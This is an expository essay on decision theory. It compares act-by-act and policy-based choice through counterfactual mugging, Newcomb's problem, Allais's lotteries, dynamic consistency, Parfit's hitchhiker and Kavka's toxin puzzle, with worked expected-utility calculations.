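# Choosing by policy across possible worlds in one-shot dilemmas

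## Acts, policies and possible worlds: the standard way to evaluate a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know what its choice will bring. Philosophers, economists and statisticians work on it, and they seldom disagree about everyday choices, but they do disagree about certain one-time offers, such as the following one.

A stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he pays you $10,000, but only if he foresees that you would have paid on tails.

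Before the toss, being someone who pays has an average gain of $4,950, because half the time it brings in $10,000 and half the time it costs $100. Once the coin lands tails, you can't get the $10,000 whatever you do, and paying the $100 gets you nothing. Your tastes haven't changed, and you knew tails was possible. In this case, which decision theorists call counterfactual mugging, you have to choose between judging the payment as a single act, given that the coin landed tails, and judging it as part of a policy that covers both ways the coin could have landed.

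A short proof shows that, for most decisions, judging by act and judging by policy lead to the same choice. The proof rests on a few assumptions, and the stranger's offer violates one of them.

### Worlds, probabilities and utilities

A *possible world* is one complete way things might go, with a probability attached. The definition leaves open whether such worlds exist or are only tools for calculation. To evaluate a choice, the theorist leaves the agent's own choices out of the description of each world and adds them separately. The stranger's offer needs only two worlds, heads and tails, each with probability one half.

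The *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the worlds before a particular observation. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Because a world is complete, it includes the observation the agent makes in it. Updating therefore rules out the worlds that do not fit the observation and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. In symbols, P(w|o) = P(w)/P(o) for every world w in which the agent observes o, and zero for every other world. For example, once the agent sees the coin land tails, every world in which it landed heads has probability zero. To judge something *ex ante* is to judge it using the prior, from before the relevant observation.

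*Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, staying dry without it is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella therefore has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three values were 4, 8 and 2, the walker would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

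Utility differs from money because an extra dollar usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one. In the examples from here on, one dollar equals one unit of utility, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

One traditional argument for maximising this average is that doing so works out better in the long run, but that gives little reason to do it when an offer comes only once. Another argument relies on representation theorems. These show that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain constraints (such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C), then there are probabilities and utilities on which the agent already ranks acts by expected utility. This argument also applies to one-off choices, but only for someone who accepts the constraints.

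### Two rules, and why they usually agree

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might find itself in. Write π for a policy and π(o) for the action it assigns to observation o. *Policy evaluation* means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, and then doing what it prescribes:

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

Some writers call this updateless choice, because the agent picks the policy without first updating on what it has seen. *Act-by-act evaluation* means updating first. At each observation o the agent picks the action a that maximises

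Σ_w P(w|o) · u(w, a)

U(w, π) is the utility of world w to an agent with policy π. It may depend on any part of π, including what the agent would have done in situations that never came up, whereas u(w, a) depends only on what the agent actually does in w.

Suppose that this second, narrower kind of dependence is all there is. Write o(w) for what the agent observes in w. Then U(w, π) = u(w, π(o(w))), and grouping the worlds by observation gives

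V(π) = Σ_o P(o) · [ Σ_w P(w|o) · u(w, π(o)) ]

The bracket for a given observation o contains only one entry of the policy, π(o), so changing what you would do after another observation doesn't affect it. You can therefore maximise the whole sum by maximising each bracket separately, which is what act-by-act evaluation does. The factor P(o) is a positive constant, so it doesn't change which action is best. The two rules pick the same actions, apart from ties and observations with prior probability zero.

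Suppose the umbrella case now includes a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the day turns out wet or dry. There are now four worlds: rain forecast and rain (probability 0.48), dry forecast and rain (0.12), rain forecast and dry (0.08), and dry forecast and dry (0.32). With two forecasts and two actions, there are four policies, which have the following values under the prior.

| Policy | Expected utility |
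|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5.0 |
| Always leave it | 4.0 |
| Take it on a rain forecast, leave it on a dry one | 6.0 |
| Leave it on a rain forecast, take it on a dry one | 3.0 |

A walker who chooses act by act waits for the forecast instead of drawing up this table. If it forecasts rain, her probability of rain rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, so taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it about 1.4. If it forecasts a dry day, her probability of a dry day is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, so leaving the umbrella has an expected value of about 7.3, compared with 5 for taking it. She therefore takes the umbrella after a rain forecast and leaves it after a dry one, which is also the best policy in the table.

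Statisticians use this result routinely. *Lec1 decision*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, gives it as a theorem about expected loss instead of utility. A rule that minimises expected loss after each possible observation also minimises expected loss under the prior. In the notes' example, a late riser has seven minutes to get to class. He will be two minutes late if he walks and between zero and five minutes late if he takes the bus, depending on traffic that he can only glimpse from the door. If all four traffic conditions are equally likely, his best rule is to take the bus when the road looks clear and walk when it looks busy. He could work this out the night before, but by the theorem he loses nothing by waiting to decide on the doorstep.

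### What breaks the split

The proof assumed that each world's utility depends only on what the agent does in that world. This assumption fails when there is a predictor, an agent who reliably foresees what you would do in a described situation and acts on that prediction. In the stranger's offer, your payoff in the heads world depends on your policy's entry for tails. That entry therefore appears in two brackets, and maximising the tails bracket alone leaves out the $10,000 in the heads bracket.

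A predictor can also decide whether a situation arises. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that has grown rich on the stock market and a blackmailer who can predict it perfectly because he has read its code. He has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the program can stop it by paying him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is sure the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is better than refusing, so an agent that chooses act by act pays. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent has a policy of refusing, he doesn't release it. Here o(w) is no longer a fixed fact about the world, because what the agent observes depends on its policy.

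Soares and Fallenstein conclude that policy evaluation is the better method wherever the two differ. They point out that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the one that mimics updating, while an agent that updates cannot always mimic the best policy. The arithmetic is right, because act-by-act choices together make up one of the available policies and so cannot beat the best one. But the comparison scores agents by their average over the prior, which is the standard in dispute. Someone who has already seen tails, and who cares only about what happens after that, is $100 worse off for having followed the best policy.

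Another worry is that the best plan from an earlier standpoint may be a bad guide for someone who did not carry out the earlier part of it. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* gives an example, with a set-up from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you preregistered last year, you get $100 off, but you cannot remember whether you did. The best plan was to preregister and then sign, for a gain of $50. If p is your probability of having preregistered, signing now is worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, so you should sign only if p is at least one half. "It was rational to commit, so act as if you had" is therefore a bad general principle. Barnett accepts this and holds that a careful policy-based theory gives the same answer about the gym. The case differs importantly from the stranger's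 offer, where the prize depends on what you would do on tails and there is no earlier step, like filling in the gym's form, that you could have missed.

Trouble can also arise without a predictor, when an agent cannot tell two decision points apart and so makes the same observation twice in one world. A policy has a single entry for that observation and so settles both actions together, whereas someone judging a single act varies one action and holds the other fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, showed that an agent in this position can make the best available plan and then, when it is time to act, calculate that it should do something else. With perfect recall, they note, it makes no difference when the agent decides. Their result is odd because, as Battigalli (1997) stresses, the agent's preferences over outcomes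 stay the same throughout.

The proof also fails if the agent's preferences do not have the expected-utility form, because then there is no weighted sum to split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among the four main challenges to expected utility theory, and an invented example shows how it can make the proof fail. An agent scores any gamble at its average payout minus a tenth of the gap between the best and worst payouts. If a fair coin lands heads, a second toss pays her $200 or nothing. If it lands tails, she may choose between $90 for certain and that same second toss.

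Before the coin is tossed, planning to gamble on tails has an average of $100 and a gap of $200, so it scores 80. Planning to take the $90 has an average of $95 and the same gap, because the heads side already contains both extremes, so it scores 75. She therefore plans to gamble. Once the coin has landed tails, the certain $90 scores 90 and the gamble still scores 80, so she wants the $90. Her preference changes even though there is no predictor and she forgets nothing, because she counted the possible heads payouts when she scored the plan and dropped them when she updated. Departures from expected utility do not always have this effect. In the bus example, someone who guards against the worst traffic will plan to walk regardless of what he sees, and he will still want to walk after he has looked.

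### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that introduced predictors to decision theory, and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. You face two boxes, an open one containing $1,000 and a closed one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected you to take both.

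| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the version Barnett uses, the predictor has made predictions about 200 people, 100 who made each choice, and was wrong about one person in each group, so he is 99% reliable.

In each column of the table taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Two theories of choice divide over which of these facts should count. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. As formulas, with w now standing for the contents of the closed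 box, they differ by one symbol:

EDT: Σ_w P(w|a) · u(w, a)

CDT: Σ_w P(w) · u(w, a)

EDT weights each world w by its probability given the act, P(w|a), while CDT uses its probability regardless of the act, P(w), provided that w covers only things the agent cannot influence. The two weightings can differ because one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, you should think heads more likely on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second. When the worlds are independent of the act, as the weather is of taking the umbrella, P(w|a) equals P(w) and the theories agree.

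Against a 99% predictor they do not. A follower of EDT calculates:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. Barnett notes that, with these sums at stake, EDT would favour one-boxing even if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as the predictor was right more than 50.05% of the time.

A follower of CDT assigns some probability x to the million already being there. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000x. Taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000x + $1,000(1 − x), which simplifies to $1,000,000x + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever x is, so she takes both.

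One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if two-boxing is rational. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality. From the chooser's standpoint, the closed box holds some fixed amount N, so one-boxing yields N and two-boxing yields N + $1,000. Some causal decision theorists add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational. This position is stable, but it requires opposite verdicts on the disposition and the act. Barnett agrees that the appeal to riches fails as an argument, since it evaluates the act from a standpoint the agent does not occupy, but he still one-boxes. In his view, choosing one box is also choosing to have been the kind of agent who takes one box, which is the kind the predictor was looking for.

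Policy evaluation also favors one-boxing. If the two worlds are "the predictor reads you correctly" (probability 0.99) and "the predictor misreads you" (0.01), a policy of one-boxing is worth $990,000 and a policy of two-boxing $11,000, the same figures as on EDT. Causal reasoning can also favor one-boxing. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw the agent's decision rule as a separate node in a causal diagram, upstream of both the act and the prediction. Someone who reasons causally about which rule to have, rather than which act to perform, will one-box.

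Newcomb's problem in this basic form is simpler than the stranger's offer because you don't see what is in the closed box before you choose. You have no observation to update on, and the only dispute is whether the prediction should count as depending on your choice. In MacDermott and colleagues' formulas for CDT and EDT, the agent conditions on whatever it has observed, so both are act-by-act theories. Once the stranger's coin has landed tails, the probability of heads is zero whether you pay or not. Paying can neither cause you to get the $10,000 nor be evidence that you will, so the follower of EDT, who gave up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, keeps her $100 just as the follower of CDT does.

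## Lotteries in two stages: whether a branch that did not happen may count

Decades before anyone wrote about the stranger's offer, economists argued about how much weight to give to things that didn't happen. Their argument involved no predictor. It began with two choice problems that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people answer them in a way that no expected-utility maximiser could. Someone who answers this way can make a plan, see a chance event turn out in a way she knew was possible, and then no longer want to follow the plan.

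### Allais's lotteries

In the first choice, you can have $1 million for certain (A) or a gamble (B) with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can have an 11% chance of $1 million (C) or a 10% chance of $5 million (D), and you get nothing if you don't win. People tend to choose A over B, and D over C. To see why this is odd, suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each lottery.

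| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same as each other, and so do C and D. Cover the last column and the two choices are identical. An expected-utility maximiser does in effect cover it, because a prize that both options share adds the same amount to each. Preferring A to B means

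u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

and taking 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

Preferring D to C means

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0)

and taking 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves the previous inequality the other way round. No utilities satisfy both, so it doesn't help to point out that the fifth million means less than the first. The pair violates the *independence axiom*, which requires that mixing two options with the same third thing, in the same proportion, never reverses your preference between them.

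The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses a version with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500, so the puzzle doesn't depend on enormous sums. It reports that many people think the extra 1% chance of winning nothing matters more when the alternative is a sure prize than when they will probably win nothing anyway. Some explain this difference by regret.

### A plan she wants to drop

A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they happen, with a branch for each option or outcome. In the tree for the second pair, the ticket is drawn first. With probability 0.89 its number is from 12 to 100, and you get nothing. With probability 0.11 its number is from 1 to 11, and you then choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. A policy of taking the million gives you C, and a policy of gambling gives you D, because 0.11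 × 10/11 = 0.10.

Someone with Allais's preferences prefers D to C, so she plans to gamble. Suppose she then wins the draw and can have a million for certain. The same preference for certainty that made her choose A may well make her want to take it.

A trader can profit from this. Suppose she holds C and agrees to pay him $100 to exchange it for D. If her ticket is numbered 12 to 100, she has lost $100. If it is numbered 1 to 11, he offers to exchange the gamble for the sure million for another $100, and she agrees again. She ends up with $1 million minus $200. She would have been better off keeping C, whichever ticket came up.

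Not everyone with these preferences would switch at this point, since a 10/11 chance of $5 million is attractive too. But anyone who would stay with the gamble here would want to switch in another tree, which pays $1 million instead of nothing on tickets 12 to 100. Her policies in that tree amount to A and B, so she plans to take the million, but when she learns that her ticket is one of 1 to 11, she wants to gamble. The choice after the draw is the same in both trees, so whichever option she prefers at that point, she will want to drop her plan in one of them.

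### Separability and Hammond's argument

This conclusion assumes *separability*, the standard principle that an agent at a later point in the tree should judge what remains as if the rest had never existed. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call this principle consequentialism, as many economists do, though it has little to do with the moral theory of that name. Act-by-act evaluation satisfies separability.

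Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish a second assumption, *reduction*, under which you should value a plan exactly as you would value a one-shot lottery with the same prizes and chances. This assumption allowed the plan to gamble to stand in for D. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, at each choice she reaches, she carries out the plan she chose at the start. Given separability and reduction, someone with Allais's preferences cannot be dynamically consistent in every decision tree.

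The economist Peter Hammond turned this into an argument for expected utility. His paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) models decisions as trees containing choices, chance events with known probabilities, and points where an uncertain state of the world is revealed. In the central step, you prefer X to Y and face a tree in which, with probability p, you get to choose between them, and otherwise you receive Z.

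- By separability, you will pick X if you get to choose, whatever Z is.
- If you are consistent, picking X was also your plan.
- By reduction, you must then prefer the one-shot lottery "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".

That is the independence axiom. In Allais's case, p is 0.11, X and Y are the million and the gamble in your order of preference, and Z is $1 million in one tree and nothing in the other. Hammond also derives a consistent ranking of options from choice in trees. If he also assumes that preferences don't jump when probabilities change slightly, the agent must rank lotteries by expected utility.

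The argument is valid, and it seems to count heavily against departing from expected utility. But it assumes separability, which anyone who thinks the other tickets still matter denies. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) also shows how ordering and independence follow from plausible conditions on choice in decision trees, then argues that those conditions can conflict with one another.

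### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Theorists distinguish three ways for a person with Allais's preferences to go through the tree, and the trader's two offers show how they differ.

A *naive* chooser takes the first step of whichever plan she likes best at the moment, without considering whether she will finish it, so she pays both fees.

A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards. She foresees that she will take the million if she gets to choose, so she sees no point in paying for D and keeps C. The trader makes no money from her, but she doesn't get D, which she wanted more. She would pay a little in advance for a device that locked her into the gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows he won't want to sail on once he hears the sirens.

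A *resolute* chooser, in McClennen's sense, picks the plan that is best as judged at the start and carries it out. She pays the first $100, refuses to pay the second, and gambles. Of the three choosers, she is closest to someone who evaluates policies, although she ranks them by something other than expected utility.

Resolute choice is hard to square with the ordinary idea of preference. If the person in Allais's tree would rather have the million once it is available, it is unclear in what sense she prefers to gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if she cares about keeping to her plans, the description of the outcomes should include that, and then gambling is simply what she prefers. Alternatively, defenders of resolute choice may have in mind trees whose later "choices" are not really open. The encyclopedia also points out that resolute choice was never meant for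 Ulysses, whose tastes change when he hears the song. In Allais's tree, the person's tastes stay the same when a ticket comes up.

### The mother who tosses a coin

The economist Mark Machina gave an answer that doesn't require her to act against her preferences. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he rejects separability for people whose preferences do not have the expected-utility form. He argues that someone who ran a risk that did not come about still ran it, and that her later preferences may reasonably depend on it.

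His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. An expected-utility maximiser who cared only about who gets the treat could not have this preference, since a lottery between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as each of them. She tosses the coin, and one child wins. The loser objects that the mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away, so she ought to toss again. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, and would have to agree again after every toss. She answers that the child has already had a chance.

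Her answer is sensible, and Bradley and Stefánsson explain that a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If she tosses again only because the first toss went against this child, the child's overall chance of getting the treat is 1/2 + 1/4, or three quarters, and the other child's is one quarter.

Bradley and Stefánsson also give a harder case, in which keeping to the plan means giving up some benefit. In a version with money, you can give $100 to Robbie, or toss a coin to decide which of two other people gets $99. You don't care who gets the money, but you would like to spread the chances, so you plan to toss. After the coin lands, you could still give Robbie the $100, which is a dollar more than the winner would get. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a chance can be worth having even for someone who ends up with nothing, and that you would be taking it back by ignoring the result.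 You therefore still have a reason to give the $99 after the toss. You can also foresee that you will act on this reason, so your choice is sophisticated as well as resolute. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination "wise choice".

This defence of sticking to a plan doesn't cover every departure from expected utility. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, because they know the chance of red is one third. They would also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because they know the chance of the former is two thirds. Now suppose they learn, before the bet is final, that the ball will not be green. Both choices are now between red and black, and people who consider only the remaining possibilities must want to change one of their bets. Bradley and Stefánsson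 think they should be free to change it, because the bet on black or green was attractive for its known chance, and that advantage disappears once green is ruled out. Refusing to reconsider would mean ignoring what they had learned. In this case Bradley and Stefánsson give up reduction and keep separability.

Allais's tree seems closer to the urn than to the mother's coin. Her toss gave each child a chance, and the losing child has no further claim on her. But when your ticket turns out to be one of the first 11, choosing the million takes back nothing that anyone has received. Machina's position allows you to care that you ran an 89% risk of getting nothing, but it is harder to say why you should.

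### Describing the outcome in full

An obvious reply to Machina is that his outcomes are incomplete. "The winner gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "a child gets the treat because the mother ignored the toss". If the tree lists these separately, the mother can consider only what remains and still refuse to toss again, because the history she cares about is part of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this preserves separability, at least formally, but add that the one-shot version of the problem then needs the same finer descriptions. In their view, the mother's preferences can be defended against the charge of inconsistency whichever way we draw the tree.

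The same move has a different result in Allais's case. Suppose that regret explains the usual answers, so that the $0 in B is worse than the $0 in D because the person turned down a sure million to get it. The usual answers are then consistent with expected utility, because the two choices no longer contain the same prizes. But someone who gambles in the tree and loses has also turned down a sure million, so she will feel the same regret. Her plan to gamble is therefore not equivalent to D. She may reasonably choose D in the one-shot lottery and plan from the start to take the million in the tree. She then has no plan to abandon and nothing to sell the trader, and the 89% chance that she would get nothing does not affect her choice after the draw.

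The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, however, that describing outcomes more finely would excuse any violation of expected utility, leaving the theory with no advice to give. One solution is to count only differences between outcomes that a person could reasonably care about. Another is to treat expected utility as a way of organising someone's preferences rather than a test they might fail. Fairness to a child is easily something a person could reasonably care about, but a bare wish to honour the tickets that did not come up is more doubtful.

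In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak replies to Richard Pettigrew and says why she thinks the strategy fails for attitudes to risk. Pettigrew had found a way to turn her agents into expected-utility maximisers by treating the gamble that led to each outcome as part of that outcome. In Buchak's example, three outcomes that the agent values at 3, 5 and 6 get new values of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now ranks last. Subtracting 3 from each original value changes none of the agent's choices, but the new values are then 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst outcome ranks last instead. It is hard to see what such numbers could measure.

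### Buchak on who makes the plan

Buchak's own theory leaves the outcomes as they are and adds a third ingredient to probability and utility, the weight the agent gives to the worse possibilities. To calculate *risk-weighted expected utility*, you start with the utility of the worst outcome. You then add each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example is an agent named Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p², so an improvement with a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

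If Rhoda's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, then A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. She therefore makes both of Allais's usual choices, A over B and D over C. But once she learns that her ticket is one of 1 to 11, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the sure million is worth 1. She will then want to gamble, so she would drop her plan in the tree built from A and B, where she had planned to take the sure million.

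Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses between A and B, whether her ticket is one of 1 to 11, and to pay her $1,000 for listening. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will gamble if she learns that it is. Listening therefore amounts to accepting B plus $1,000, which she likes less than A, so she turns down the offer. Yet she could have listened, kept the $1,000 and taken the million anyway. An expected-utility maximiser would never refuse such an offer, because she always wants free information that might bear on her decision, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.

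Rachael Briggs objects that Rhoda has passed over a strategy that is better by her own standards, even though every step of it was open to her. Buchak replies that this depends on what an agent is. If an agent is a series of momentary selves, each of which can influence the later ones but cannot choose for them, then sophisticated choice makes sense, and no self can choose "listen, then take the million". Rhoda before the news and Rhoda after it are like two players in a game that ends badly for both, although each did her best given what the other would do. Most game theorists call such results unfortunate rather than irrational. If instead the agent is one person who lasts through time and chooses whole plans, then resolute choice is natural, and Rhoda listens, takes the $1,000 and then takes the million.

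Buchak doesn't decide between these two pictures, though she suggests that resolute choice may be better if a person's stages belong together in a way that separate people do not. She rejects the mixture that Briggs's objection depends on, in which Rhoda treats her later choice as outside her control and we blame her for not controlling it. This seems right, and it means that we cannot tell from the trees alone whether a plan has any authority over the person who has to carry it out.

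### When nobody predicts anything

None of this creates a conflict for an expected-utility maximiser. The earlier proof showed that, without a predictor, she will still want to do what she planned as long as she can tell her decision points apart.

Other people can give weight to a branch that did not happen without contradicting themselves, if they give up separability or count the history as part of the outcome, but they don't have to. The mother who wants to be fair has a reason to care how the coin might have landed, and someone who doesn't share her concern is not making a mistake.

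A branch that did not happen sometimes contains choices as well as prizes, so an agent who lets it count must also consider what she would have chosen there. The usual method holds those choices fixed. Wakker's *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* proposes "strategic updating", which doesn't hold them fixed but still keeps the agent consistent with her original plan. Under either method, the choices she never faced matter only because of how she feels about risk, since they don't change what she is paid on the branch she is on.

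In the stranger's offer, a payment depends on a choice the agent never faced. Hammond's trees cannot represent such a payment, because they fix the prize at the end of each path by the choices and chances along that path. So his argument does not show that an expected-utility maximiser will want to carry out her best plan once the coin lands tails. Machina's defence gives her no reason to hand over the $100 either, if she values each dollar equally and has no special feeling about risk or fairness.

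## Predictions you can see: Parfit's hitchhiker and the bomb

In Newcomb's problem, you choose before you know what the predictor did. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which you already know the prediction when you choose, because you would be dead if it had been different.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version of Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers to take you to town if you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine once you get there. She has no way to make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether people are lying. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. You say that you will pay, she believes you, and soon you are safely at the cash machine.

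### Why the traveller doesn't pay

Once the traveller is in town, every world in which the driver left her behind has probability zero.

A follower of CDT then compares the effects of paying and not paying. Neither can send her back to the desert, and paying costs $1,000, so she keeps the money. A follower of EDT asks which act would be better news. In the desert, learning that she was going to pay would have been excellent news, because it would have meant that the driver would probably take her. In town she already knows that the driver took her, and she would learn from paying only that she is $1,000 poorer, so she keeps the money too.

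Unfortunately, both can foresee this while still in the desert. If either says she will pay, she is lying, and the driver almost always detects the lie and drives off. Judged in advance, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Driver reads you correctly (0.99) | Driver misreads you (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse in town | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

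Paying is better by $979,010, and it would still be better if the driver were right only slightly more than half the time.

An agent who follows EDT gets rich in Newcomb's problem, but here she does as badly as one who follows CDT, because her choice can be evidence only about things she doesn't yet know. As with the blackmailer's computer virus, the agent's policy helps determine whether she ever faces the choice.

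### Two full boxes

You can change Newcomb's problem in the same way by making both boxes transparent, a version Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if he expects you to leave the $1,000 in the first box when you see that both are full. If you do see two full boxes, taking both gets you $1,001,000 and taking only the second gets you $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and EDT take both, so they almost never see the $1,000,000.

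Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. The million corresponds to the rescue, and the $1,000 in the other box to the driver's fee. Yet many people think you should pay the driver, while most think you should take both boxes. They suggest that the driver's story has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life, and they conclude that we shouldn't trust intuitions about either case very much.

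This explanation also helps their opponents. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that you can often make a follower of CDT cooperate by changing what she cares about. If keeping her word is worth more than $1,000 to the traveller, she should already pay according to CDT, and the driver will take her. So the hitchhiker case tests a theory of choice only if we suppose that she feels no gratitude or guilt and cares only about her life and her money.

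An agent who follows EDT also expects less money when she can see into the boxes. When the box is closed, she takes it alone and expects $990,000. When she can see inside, she takes both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor knows this, so she expects $11,000. She would therefore pay a great deal for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because information you are free to ignore shouldn't make you worse off.

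### Kavka's toxin

The driver is looking for a sincere intention to pay, and it isn't obvious that a rational traveller can have one. The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised this difficulty in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable machine will read your intention at midnight, and if you have the intention to drink, the billionaire will pay you in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You aren't allowed to arrange any outside incentive to drink, such as a bet with a friend.

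By tomorrow afternoon the money will be in your account or it won't, and drinking will only make you ill. You know tonight that you will think this, so you expect not to drink. But it seems impossible to intend to do something while being sure that you won't. Kavka concluded that you can't form an intention merely because having it would benefit you. You also need a reason to do what you intend.

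His conclusion fits the common view that a desire and a belief together make a complete reason for acting. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, gives the example of someone refuelling a lawnmower because she wants to mow a lawn and believes she must refuel the mower to do it. Her intention to mow adds nothing to that reason. In Kavka's case, you want the million, but by the afternoon you don't believe that drinking will get it.

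Yet Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, notes that a decision about the future seems to have rational authority over you, so that you later act because you decided to and are in control of yourself, rather than forced by a mechanism that the decision set off. If so, you might drink the toxin because you decided to. But you made that decision for a benefit that you keep even if you don't drink it, and it is hard to see why such a decision should have authority over you the next day.

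The hitchhiker's case challenges Kavka's conclusion more strongly if the driver predicts what the traveller will do in town as well as reading what she intends now. A traveller who sincerely intends to pay and then changes her mind would fool a driver who reads only intentions, but usually not one who also predicts what she will do.

### Gauthier and functional decision theory

A resolute chooser, who keeps to the plan that was best at the start, pays the driver. David Gauthier reached a similar result in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which defends what he called constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser keeps her side of a mutually beneficial bargain with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. Other people can tell to some extent what she is like, so they offer her bargains that they wouldn't offer a cheat. Gauthier argued that this disposition is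 rational to have, and that acting on a rational disposition is also rational. A causal decision theorist can accept the first claim and reject the second, as some do about Newcomb's problem.

Gauthier's later *Assure and Threaten* (1994) proposed a different test, on which you should carry out a plan as long as doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The traveller should therefore pay, because she ends up alive and $1,000 poorer, and without the plan she would probably be dead. By the same test you should drink Kavka's toxin, since getting a million dollars and being ill for a day is better than getting no money and staying well.

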